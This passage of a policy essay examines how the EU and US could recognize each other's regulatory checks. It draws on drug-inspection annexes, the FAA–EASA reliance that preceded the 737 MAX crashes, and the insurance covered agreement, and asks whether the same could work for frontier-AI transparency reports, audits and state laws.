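Under the original drug annex, the FDA had three years to decide whether each EU country's inspection system was equivalent to its own. The period ended before it had done so, and American and European inspectors kept visiting the same factories for more than a decade afterwards.

Congress removed a legal obstacle in 2012 by giving the FDA explicit power to recognize foreign governments' drug inspections. The FDA also found an easier way to assess its EU counterparts. They already audited one another, and FDA staff began observing those audits in 2014. The staff could see how Swedish inspectors worked in a Swedish factory and how auditors from other member states assessed them.

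In 2017 the two sides rewrote the annex to test for "capability" instead of equivalence. The FDA now asks whether an inspectorate has the legal power to inspect, enough trained staff, safeguards against conflicts of interest, and the means to act when it finds a danger to patients. An inspectorate can pass even if it organizes its work differently from the FDA. It helps that inspectors on both sides already apply much the same rules, known as good manufacturing practice.

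Recognition could also start before every assessment was finished. The Commission confirmed the FDA's capability in mid-2017, and the FDA began relying on eight European inspectorates on 1 November. It added others as they passed, and Slovakia completed the list of 28 countries on 11 July 2019. In 1998, by contrast, a delay in one annex could hold up two others.

If a factory in Ireland makes tablets for the American market, the FDA can now use the Irish inspectors' report instead of sending its own team, which can inspect a riskier site elsewhere. The number of visits this has saved is hard to estimate, because the FDA already chose sites by risk and might have skipped some of them anyway. The reports clearly helped in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of the FDA's foreign inspections but it could still use European ones. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to retest batches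 of medicine that an American manufacturer has already tested.

Both sides kept the right to send their own inspectors. They postponed a decision on human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. In 2023 they extended the annex to veterinary medicines, again approving inspectorates country by country.

### The promise on cars

In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States said they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. This would go much further than the 1998 agreement, because each side would accept the other's rules. The statement is a political commitment that set no timetable for the car standards and did not itself change either side's law.

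EU and US car safety rules differ in content and enforcement. American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government tests some of them after they go on sale. In the EU, a national authority must approve a model before it goes on sale. European safety groups object that American rules lack some EU requirements, such as crash tests to protect pedestrians. The only governments that broadly recognize each other's product rules also share institutions that can settle such disputes, and the EU and US have no such institutions.

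The closest transatlantic success of this kind is a 2004 agreement on marine equipment such as life jackets. According to USTR, the US trade negotiator, it lets a manufacturer sell in both markets by meeting one set of requirements. But both sides had already based their requirements on International Maritime Organization rules. In a 2004 paper that Nicolaidis and Shaffer discuss, the Commission concluded from the 1998 agreement that agreements on testing alone had proved unworkable, and said it preferred to start from common or equivalent standards. The later success with drug inspections suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least where the rules are already similar.

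### What trade law allows

The World Trade Organization (WTO) encourages recognition but seldom requires it. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods and treats product rules and testing separately. Under Article 2.7, a country must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign product rules that fulfill the aims of its own. Article 6 is firmer on testing, because a country must accept foreign test results "whenever possible" if it is satisfied that they give equivalent assurance. The country may first ask for proof that the foreign laboratory is competent, and must take any accreditation to international standards into account.

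Article VII of the WTO's services agreement covers recognition, mainly of the licenses, certificates and qualifications of companies and people that supply services. A government may recognize one country's licenses without recognizing everyone's. But if it does so by agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join that agreement or to reach a comparable one. If it acts alone, it must let them show that their licenses deserve the same treatment. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries in similar positions.

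It is unclear which agreement covers an AI model. A model inside a robot is part of a good, but one that a customer in Madrid uses over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO members have never settled how to classify downloaded software. Disclosure duties add to the uncertainty because they require a company to write reports, and so may not count as rules on a product's characteristics or as licenses to supply a service.

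The answer is clearer for auditors, because auditing is a service. If the United States accepted AI auditors that the EU had licensed, it would have to let Britain, Japan and even China argue that their auditors qualify too. It could still refuse them, and it could invoke the national security exception. A government could avoid most disputes by publishing criteria that any country can try to meet. The practical risk of losing a case is also small now, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019.

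### Could AI auditors work across borders?

The EU and the American states want outsiders to check different things.

| Check | Who may do it | What it examines | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Whether the developer met its duties on frameworks and published reports | The public and the state, in redacted form |
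| Verification under the federal FRONTIER Act, if it passes | An organization licensed by the Commerce Department | Whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough | The Commerce Department; the public sees a redacted version |
| External evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice | A qualified independent evaluator | The model and its risks | The AI Office, through the model report |

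An Illinois audit therefore could not replace an evaluation under the Code. But one organization could do both in a single engagement, as device auditors do for five countries, so the developer would have to open its records and explain its systems only once.

Illinois and the EU apparently need no agreement to accept each other's auditors. Illinois does not license auditors, so a European firm could conduct the audits if it meets the state's requirements for competence and independence. The Code does not seem to require evaluators to be based in the EU. Article 39 of the AI Act, which covers foreign assessment bodies, applies to high-risk AI systems rather than frontier models.

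The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make.

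The bill's licensing provisions do not mention verifiers approved by a foreign government. A European organization could apply for a license or work as a subcontractor to an American verifier, which would remain responsible for the assessment. If the United States simply accepted the organization's European approval, the organization would lack the bill's protection from most lawsuits, which covers only verifiers with an American license. A future agreement could solve this by giving European AI verifiers the same legal status as American ones, as the electrical safety annex would have done for listed European laboratories.

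### What accreditation would require

Accreditation means that a recognized body assesses the organizations that do the auditing or testing. For AI, it would have to start with written criteria for what an auditor must be able to do. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard, sets requirements for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems. It could help with an audit like the one in Illinois, but it would be much less useful for judging whether an evaluator can tell if a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

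Accreditation bodies already send the same sample to several laboratories and check whether the results agree. The AI Office and an American agency could test that skill in the same way, by giving two evaluators the same model, with the same access and time, and comparing their findings. If one found a dangerous capability that the other had missed, the regulators would learn more than they could from either organization's paperwork. They would have to repeat the test often, since a method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's.

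They would also have to agree on how independent auditors must be. Illinois forbids a financial interest between the auditor and the developer it audits, while the federal bill would require independence from the whole AI industry. A firm that earns most of its income from other AI companies might meet the Illinois rule but fail the federal one. The stricter federal rule is safer but could leave very few qualified organizations, because much of the expertise is in the industry.

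Someone would also have to observe the auditors at work. OSHA would not leave this to European authorities, but the FDA came to trust European inspectorates after its own staff observed their audits. An American agency could send staff to observe a European evaluator during a real assessment, and the AI Office could do the same in the United States. Developers would have to admit these observers and would want them bound by the same secrecy rules as the evaluators.

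## What happens when the trusted regulator fails?

Before the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's aircraft approvals, they too observed each other at work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in January 2005 and asked to follow some of its certification projects, according to a European Commission proposal (2007). The agreement took effect in May 2011. Six years later, EASA relied on the agreement to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, an American airliner with a dangerous flaw in its flight-control software, which neither authority had properly understood. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

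### How Europe approves an American airliner

Suppose Boeing wants to sell a new airliner to a German airline. The FAA, as the home regulator, checks the design and issues a type certificate, which approves the design of every aircraft of that model. EASA, the host regulator, then "validates" the FAA's work and issues its own certificate. Under the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, each side accepts the other's findings but generally not its standards. The airliner must still meet European rules, but the FAA decides on most points whether it does.

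The current version of the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, in force since November 2023, has three routes to approval.

| Route | Typical use | What the host authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes and most repairs | Nothing; the home approval is enough |
| Streamlined validation | Changes that raise no new safety questions but need a new certificate | Issues the certificate without technical review, within 15 working days |
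| Technical validation | New airliners, and changes that involve new technology | Reviews selected items, then issues the certificate |

For a new airliner, EASA writes a work plan listing the items it will examine, which can include new technology, exemptions from the rules, and subjects from its published list of "safety emphasis items". Outside the plan, EASA gets only a general introduction to the aircraft. Its staff must give a reason before they review a test report or other compliance document. The agreement's annex on design approvals, the FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, limits the host's involvement to 25 percent of the actions a full certification would require.

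When EASA relied on the FAA, it was also relying partly on Boeing, because American law lets the FAA delegate findings to private parties. Boeing employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether many parts of a Boeing aircraft comply with the rules, and under the agreement EASA must give their findings "the same validity" as the FAA's own. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, because manufacturers have expertise that governments lack.

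### What the software did and who knew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing added software to help it meet the rules on handling near a stall, when the nose is too high and the wings lose lift. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its own review.

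Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted the software for low speeds, which made a fairly mild system much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international inquiry that the FAA set up after the crashes, found that the certification documents did not reflect these changes. No document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

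Information went missing at several points:

- The FAA's certification engineers had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to the review, and could not independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.
- The FAA board that assesses pilot training did not fully know about MCAS, because the draft pilots' manual no longer described it.
- EASA says in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS to it as either new or critical.

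EASA had concentrated on the new features it knew about, such as the engines, the cockpit displays and an electronic control for panels on the wings. It approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. A selective review can work only if the host regulator knows what to examine, and EASA relied for that knowledge on the FAA, which did not have it either.

In September 2017, the FAA and EASA agreed to check each other less. They signed a revision of their procedures that allowed more approvals without technical review, as AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reported. The revision did not affect the MAX approval, which came under an earlier version.

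### The crashes and the groundings

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond if a faulty sensor repeatedly forced the nose down. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day. The aircraft kept flying in Europe and America because the FAA, its home regulator, judged that changing the manual was enough for the time being.

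On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. This time, other authorities grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China acted on 11 March, EASA on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

EASA could act first because the agreement preserves each side's power to take immediate safety measures. A side that does so must inform the other within 15 days. EASA did not have to prove that the FAA was wrong or suspend recognition of American approvals in general. Suspension is much slower because the two sides must first consult, and the side that wants to suspend must then give written reasons and 30 days' notice.

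### What the inquiries found

The joint review included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU and China. They said that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. But the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the work on the MAX, and the office that supervised Boeing may have had too few specialists. Some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects. The experts also heard of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees making findings for the FAA.

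Its 12 recommendations included assessing how changes affect the whole aircraft and letting Boeing's delegated staff speak directly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. The review also urged the FAA to share safety information with other countries as fully as possible after an accident.

The US House inquiry was harsher. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the report's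 five main factors.

The remedy depends on whether Boeing hid information or merely failed to pass it on. Clearer procedures help when information gets lost in fragmented paperwork, but a company that wants to hide something can follow them and still leave it out. There is evidence of both. The joint review described documents so scattered that it was hard to tell whether the aircraft complied. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training experts about MCAS.

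The House report noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with FAA regulations. It concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed. The joint review also concluded that compliance does not ensure safety, because rules cannot anticipate every way complex systems interact.

### Europe's own review

EASA decided for itself when the aircraft could return to service rather than relying on the FAA. It assigned around 20 experts for about 20 months (EASA, 2020) and ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. Its review started with MCAS but soon expanded to the whole flight-control system.

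The wider review found a wiring problem unrelated to the MCAS software. A fault in one bundle of wires could also have moved the stabilizer without a command from the pilots. The wires did not meet the rules on physical separation, so the aircraft had not been fully compliant after all. Boeing had to change the wiring before the aircraft could return to service.

EASA also set conditions of its own:

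- It banned a type of approach that requires especially precise navigation, because its simulator tests did not fully show that the aircraft could fly one safely after a sensor failure.
- It recalculated the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot, on the assumption that they need a full second to notice a fault. The original figure was half a second.
- It revised the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings so that pilots can switch off a false stall warning, which had added to their workload.
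- It obtained Boeing's agreement to make the angle readings more reliable, first on the 737-10, a longer version, and then on aircraft already in service.

The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, and Brazil and Canada also cleared the aircraft before the EU did. EASA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021), the directive that ended the European grounding for foreign airlines, is dated 27 January 2021. EASA's review was more independent than the ten-week gap suggests, because EASA had worked alongside the FAA for most of the 20-month US grounding.

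A full European review in 2017 might not have prevented the crashes. According to EASA's own report, its staff had looked during the original validation at how Boeing applied the wiring rules and how pilots would handle false airspeed readings. They approved the aircraft and found serious problems in both areas only after the crashes. The later review found more because EASA spent far longer on it and knew how the aircraft had failed. A second regulator that examines a subject briefly, without knowing what can go wrong, may miss what the first one missed.

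### Has reliance recovered?

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. It also requires the FAA to approve each employee who makes findings on the agency's behalf. The FAA took back from Boeing the authority to issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, which confirms that the aircraft is fit to fly. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates, with the two alternating weeks.

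In Europe, EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in American projects, and that the agency would now act more independently (AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021)). In September 2021, EASA added systems that automatically stabilize an aircraft to its list of safety emphasis items. The current list (EASA, 2025) gives no reason for the addition, but MCAS was such a system. In December 2025, EASA added an item on safety requirements for aircraft systems. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, says EASA now examines flight controls, avionics and human factors on new Boeing aircraft much more closely than before the crashes.

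The formal rules still favor reliance. The 2023 procedures kept the limits on what the host may review, and the two authorities track their working hours and approval times with the stated aim of reducing the host's involvement. The host must also accept the home authority's classification of a project, even if it has doubts, and can check it only afterwards. But it may request compliance documents on sensitive issues linked to an accident involving a similar design, which would cover another system like MCAS. The FAA and EASA agreed at their 2026 conference to cooperate more on oversight and approvals, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*.

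EASA seems to rely on the FAA again, but it has become more careful about which parts of the FAA's work it accepts without its own review. Neither side abandoned the agreement, probably because neither had the resources to certify all of the other's aircraft from scratch.

The newer threat to recognition comes from trade policy. ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* reported that President Donald Trump announced he was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada, although he had no direct legal mandate to do so. After trade talks collapsed in August 2026, he said that Canada's Bombardier could no longer sell aircraft in the US. He also claimed that Canada had held up approval of American Gulfstream jets for ten years to protect Bombardier, which The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) called misleading. By 8 October, the blogger Boulton (2026), in *Trump Threatens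 Canadian Jets, Nothing Lands*, had counted two posts but no orders.

Like the EU's treatment of the Swiss stock exchanges, these threats would make recognition depend on a dispute about something else. The EU–US aviation agreement offers some protection against this because a party can suspend recognition only over a disagreement about findings or approvals. A party can still end the whole agreement for any reason on 60 days' notice, but certificates already issued stay valid, so airlines would not have to ground aircraft they had already bought.

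### How far does the comparison with AI go?

An AI regulator would depend on the developer's own account much as EASA depended on Boeing's. If the AI Office accepted a Californian transparency report, it would in one respect be in a weaker position than EASA was in 2017. FAA engineers had examined parts of the aircraft before certifying it, but SB 53 does not require any official to check a developer's report before publication, so the AI Office would be relying directly on the company.

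The history of MCAS also illustrates the risk that a product changes after the company has described it. A developer might test a model, write its report, and then weaken a safeguard or give the model new tools before release. A report that was accurate about the tested version would then be misleading about the one on the market. The AI Office could guard against this by requiring developers to tell it directly about such changes, even if it accepted the rest of the report. It could also publish a list of emphasis items, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and always review those itself.

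However, a type certificate is a permission, and no airline can fly passengers in an aircraft without one. If the AI Office accepted a poor report, it would lack information it needed, but it would not have declared the model safe.

Aviation authorities also work from detailed technical rules, so EASA could establish that Boeing had installed the wires incorrectly. An AI regulator that doubted a developer's risk assessment would often have no comparable rule to check it against.

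The hardest difference to overcome is that AI regulators may not find out when something has gone wrong. After the Lion Air crash, divers recovered the flight recorder within three days, and the FAA issued a worldwide warning about the faulty sensor readings within ten. If a model helped someone prepare an attack, the authorities might never trace it back to the model, let alone to a gap in a report. Regulators also cannot withdraw a model whose weights people have already downloaded. EASA used its emergency power to overrule the FAA only after two crashes, but doing so prevented a third from the same cause. An AI regulator could rely much less on correcting a failure afterwards, so it would have to do more of its checking before it relied on a foreign report.

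## Who could commit the United States?

The FAA could negotiate with Europe for the whole country because aircraft safety is a federal responsibility. No US agency has that role for frontier AI. The EU's AI Office supervises every developer of the most capable models, while the binding US duties are in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the federal government has no disclosure duty of its own to waive in return for a European concession.

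Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three state laws "essentially a national framework". If all three states accepted European reports, a developer would therefore have little left to file in the United States. But each state would have to act separately, and none has authorized its officials to accept a foreign rule.

### What the states can accept today

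The part of California's SB 53 on incident reports, reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, has a recognition clause. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. As under the Illinois clause, a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard is treated as complying with the state standard, but violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

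New York has a similar clause, but the three states differ in what they give up.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a federal rule can replace | The section on incident reporting | Only the duty to report incidents | The state Act, as far as the developer meets the federal standard |
| What must be comparable | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, audits and other duties |
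| Must the state get a copy of each incident report? | No | Yes, at the same time as the federal authorities | No |

All three clauses cover only federal rules, so a developer cannot use them to replace a Californian report with a European one. New York's law also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, according to the State Senate's bill text. A state official would probably need the legislature to change the law before excusing a developer because it had already reported to Brussels.

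Officials could still save developers some work without new powers. California and New York both require their agencies to set up an incident reporting process that covers the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An agency could presumably let a developer attach its European report as the description. The developer would still have to file on time in each state but would not have to write the description again.

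New York could also share incident reports more widely than California. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the new office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The section does not limit that phrase to American authorities, so the New York office could argue that it includes the EU's AI Office.

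International standards have a more modest role. Large developers in California and New York must describe how they incorporate these standards into their safety frameworks, but following a standard does not satisfy the rest of either law. California's Department of Technology must also consider thresholds in international standards when it recommends changes to the definitions in the state's law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Because the AI Act is a regional law, not an international standard, it could influence California this way mainly if a standards body adopted its thresholds. The legislature would still have to act on the department's advice.

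Illinois legislators considered accepting European rules directly in SB 3444, a liability bill. According to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, developers could instead have made an agreement with a federal agency. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, later co-sponsored SB 315, which became law without a European option. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, so recognizing federal rules was evidently not controversial.

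A legislature that wanted to go further could add foreign laws to the existing clause and keep its other conditions. This would be safer than writing the European requirements into the statute, as SB 3444 did. Courts in some states object when a legislature adopts another government's future rules in advance, because doing so gives away its lawmaking power. An American official would keep control if an agency had to designate each foreign rule and revoke the designation when the rule changed.

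### Can a state make a deal with Brussels?

The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and its Compact Clause requires them to get the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. Since 1893, however, the Supreme Court has generally required consent only for agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. The Court developed that test for agreements between states and has not settled whether the test also applies to agreements with foreign governments.

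In practice, states make many small arrangements with other countries. Several exchange driver's licenses with Germany and South Korea, so new residents don't have to retake the full driving test. States also recognize foreign court judgments under their own statutes. Such a statute is not an agreement, so California could avoid most of the Compact Clause problem by accepting European reports unilaterally.

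California's carbon market is a closer precedent, because a state official judged foreign rules comparable to the state's own. Companies there must hold a permit for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit, and since 2014 they have been able to use permits issued by the Canadian province of Quebec. Before California could link the two markets, its governor had to find that Quebec's program was at least as strict as California's and that California could still enforce its law.

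The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that California had made an unlawful treaty or compact and was interfering in foreign affairs. A federal district judge, William Shubb, rejected these arguments in two rulings in 2020. The Compact Clause argument failed partly because California could still change its own rules or leave the arrangement, and no joint body had regulatory power over the state. The Biden administration dropped the government's appeal, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. An AI arrangement could likewise consist of two parallel decisions, with a right to withdraw and no common regulator.

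The foreign-affairs argument is harder to dismiss, because the Supreme Court has used it to strike down a state disclosure law. In 1999, California required insurers doing business in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Many families of Holocaust victims had never received payment on such policies. The federal government preferred to settle these claims through a voluntary international commission, and President Bill Clinton signed agreements with Germany, Austria and France that relied on it. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the court ruled 5–4 that California's law was invalid because it conflicted with this federal approach.

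The comparison should worry the states, because the current administration also prefers voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a non-binding White House pledge to keep their AI in check, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). The Justice Department could argue that a state undermines this policy by giving effect to binding European rules. The department would be a likely plaintiff, because President Trump ordered it in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

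The argument looks weak on present facts. Clinton's policy was part of formal agreements with other governments to settle claims from a war, whereas the White House pledge is a promise by companies. States also have a stronger interest in the safety of products their residents use today than in insurance sold in Europe before 1945. The federal case would be stronger if Trump signed an agreement in which other countries promised to rely on voluntary measures for AI.

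A state should also be careful about how it judges foreign regulators. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance law under which state judges had passed judgment on communist governments. Assessing whether the AI Office receives complete reports and acts on them would be a much narrower and more technical task. State insurance regulators make similar assessments of foreign supervisors, and a federal statute has helped them turn the results into a transatlantic agreement.

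### How fifty insurance regulators reached a deal with Europe

Since 1945, federal law has left insurance regulation mainly to the states. State rules caused problems for European reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers. Suppose a reinsurer in Munich agreed to cover $100 million of a Florida insurer's hurricane losses. The insurer could count the whole amount on its balance sheet only if the reinsurer kept $100 million in the United States as collateral. A reinsurer licensed in Florida did not have to post any. States wanted to be sure that foreign companies would pay, but European companies complained that the rule tied up their money however financially sound they were.

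State regulators began to relax the rule themselves. Their association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), writes model laws, which have no force until a state adopts them. In 2011 it amended one to let states reduce the collateral required of reinsurers from a "qualified jurisdiction", to zero for the strongest companies. The NAIC examined how foreign authorities supervised reinsurers and whether they would share information with American regulators, then published a list of qualified jurisdictions. By January 2015 it had approved Bermuda, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

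Each state still made its own decision, but had to document its reasons for approving a country that was not on the list. Fifty regulators could therefore share one assessment of German supervision without a treaty or a vote in Congress.

The list did not satisfy the EU, because many good companies still had to post some collateral and US states could act at different times. The EU gained leverage in 2016, when its new insurance rules took effect and some member states began requiring American reinsurers to open local branches.

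Congress had already created a way to negotiate. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the law that also put swap dealers under federal regulation, it let the Treasury and the US Trade Representative jointly make "covered agreements" on insurance with foreign governments. The power has several limits:

- The agreement must concern the recognition of prudential measures, broadly the rules that keep insurers able to pay.
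- It must protect consumers to a level "substantially equivalent" to what state regulation achieves.
- The negotiators must consult four congressional committees and submit the text to them 90 days before it can take effect, but neither chamber has to vote on it.
- The Federal Insurance Office, part of the Treasury, can override a state rule only if the rule conflicts with the agreement and treats a foreign insurer worse than an American one.

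The EU and the United States signed their covered agreement on 22 September 2017. US states would stop requiring collateral from EU reinsurers that had at least $250 million in capital, met solvency standards and paid claims promptly. In return, EU countries would stop requiring American reinsurers to open local branches. Each side also agreed to leave supervision of an insurance group's worldwide business mainly to the group's home regulator.

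State regulators had only observed the talks, under confidentiality rules, and the NAIC at first criticized both the process and the result. But the agreement gave the states five years to change their laws before the federal government had to finish deciding which to override. In 2019 the NAIC rewrote its model law to match the agreement and made the new provisions part of its accreditation standards for state regulators. By the deadline in September 2022, every state had adopted them, apparently without any federal override.

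A state would have lost its collateral rule even if it did nothing, but by adopting the model law it could still check that each reinsurer met the conditions. The regulators also extended the new treatment to Bermuda, Japan and Switzerland, which had no covered agreement with the United States. They already had their own list and used the federal agreement to improve it.

AI regulation would be easier to coordinate in one respect, because only three states have frontier laws and New York largely copied California's. But the three states have no association that could examine the AI Office for all of them. The federal government also has no power over AI disclosures comparable to the one Dodd-Frank gave it over insurance.

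Without a similar statute, the president would have fewer ways to bind the states. A treaty would override state law but needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president could sign an agreement with the EU on his own authority, but its effect on state law would be uncertain. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas court procedure, even though the president was trying to carry out an international court's judgment. The Court treated *Garamendi* as one of a narrow group of cases about settling claims against foreign governments. An order that California accept European model reports would be hard to fit into that group.

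### What Congress has considered

The FRONTIER Act would give the EU a single American counterpart, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But the House bill text does not authorize anyone to treat compliance with a foreign law as compliance with the Act, or to negotiate an agreement like the one on insurance. It also does not provide for sharing developers' reports with foreign regulators. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to incident and internal-use reports to personnel with a "specific need to know", though state attorneys general could ask to receive them.

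The bill would require large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". This requirement resembles the existing state duties and would not let a developer replace an American framework with a European one.

Two less prominent provisions could be more useful. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and could choose ones that a framework written for the EU would already meet. The Under Secretary could also set the format of reports, and so could accept a European template with a short American supplement, much as the SEC does with Canadian prospectuses. A developer would still have to comply with American law, but could use mostly the same document.

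The bill would also require developers that redact a framework or model report for the public to send the Under Secretary the full text, which no state routinely receives. The AI Office would then have an American counterpart that could say whether the published versions left out anything important.

If the bill passed, the states could no longer impose their own duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting. A clause in California law recognizing European reports would then have nothing to apply to. But state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports could sue developers under the federal Act.

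The bill's sponsors had earlier shown more interest in international cooperation. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It had a section on international coalitions and the "alignment of standards". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument for American-led technical standards and cooperation with "like-minded partners". Common standards could make recognition easier later, but the July bill does not include that section. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, which shows how difficult the domestic parts already were.

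Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS. That is faster than California's 15-day limit but slower than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. If the bill became law and covered enough of the same incidents, California could accept a federal report in place of a state report, but New York and Illinois probably could not. Differences in the states' deadlines could therefore stop them from recognizing the same outside rule, even if they all wanted to.

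Anthropic has circulated its own proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the proposal would override some state laws, and that the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough. The reported dispute was about domestic matters, such as whether evaluators need a license and when the government could block a model, and does not seem to have included recognition of European rules.

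Any of these texts could include a version of the insurance power. Congress could authorize the Commerce Department to negotiate agreements on AI disclosures and require that the agreements provide a level of protection equivalent to American law. If Congress left state laws in place, it could give states several years to adapt. If it preempted them, as the FRONTIER Act would, it could let the Under Secretary designate comparable foreign reports. Such a provision would not be difficult to draft, but a federal administration would have to want to use it.

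### After the midterms

The Trump administration has opposed state and international AI laws. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition. On 1 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, launched the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The principles urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). The same day, the European Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers.

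Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, attended the same meeting and told Axios that the two systems were not so different in practice. She said Europe regulates in advance, while Americans often get similar protections through the courts, and the states have passed many rules of their own. She has a point about the results for users, but it is a weaker argument for recognition. A court settlement binds only the company that signed it and may come years after the harm. The AI Office needs a report before a model goes on the market, and could not rely on an American lawsuit to produce one.

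In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centers. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU has since renewed its push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide AI rules, but does not expect quick results.

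The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the current one passes it first. Its sponsors come from both parties and could reintroduce it with a clause on foreign reports. Trump could veto the bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Even if the bill became law, it could only authorize an agreement, because the executive branch conducts the negotiations. If Trump disliked the idea, he could leave the power unused until his term ends in January 2029.

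The administration might still accept a narrow arrangement that reduced paperwork for American companies. It could welcome a European decision to accept American reports without joining a global pact or endorsing the AI Act. But the EU could accept those reports only if American law required them, because companies could drop voluntary commitments. For now, those requirements come from the state laws that the administration opposes.

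## What does the EU AI Act already allow?

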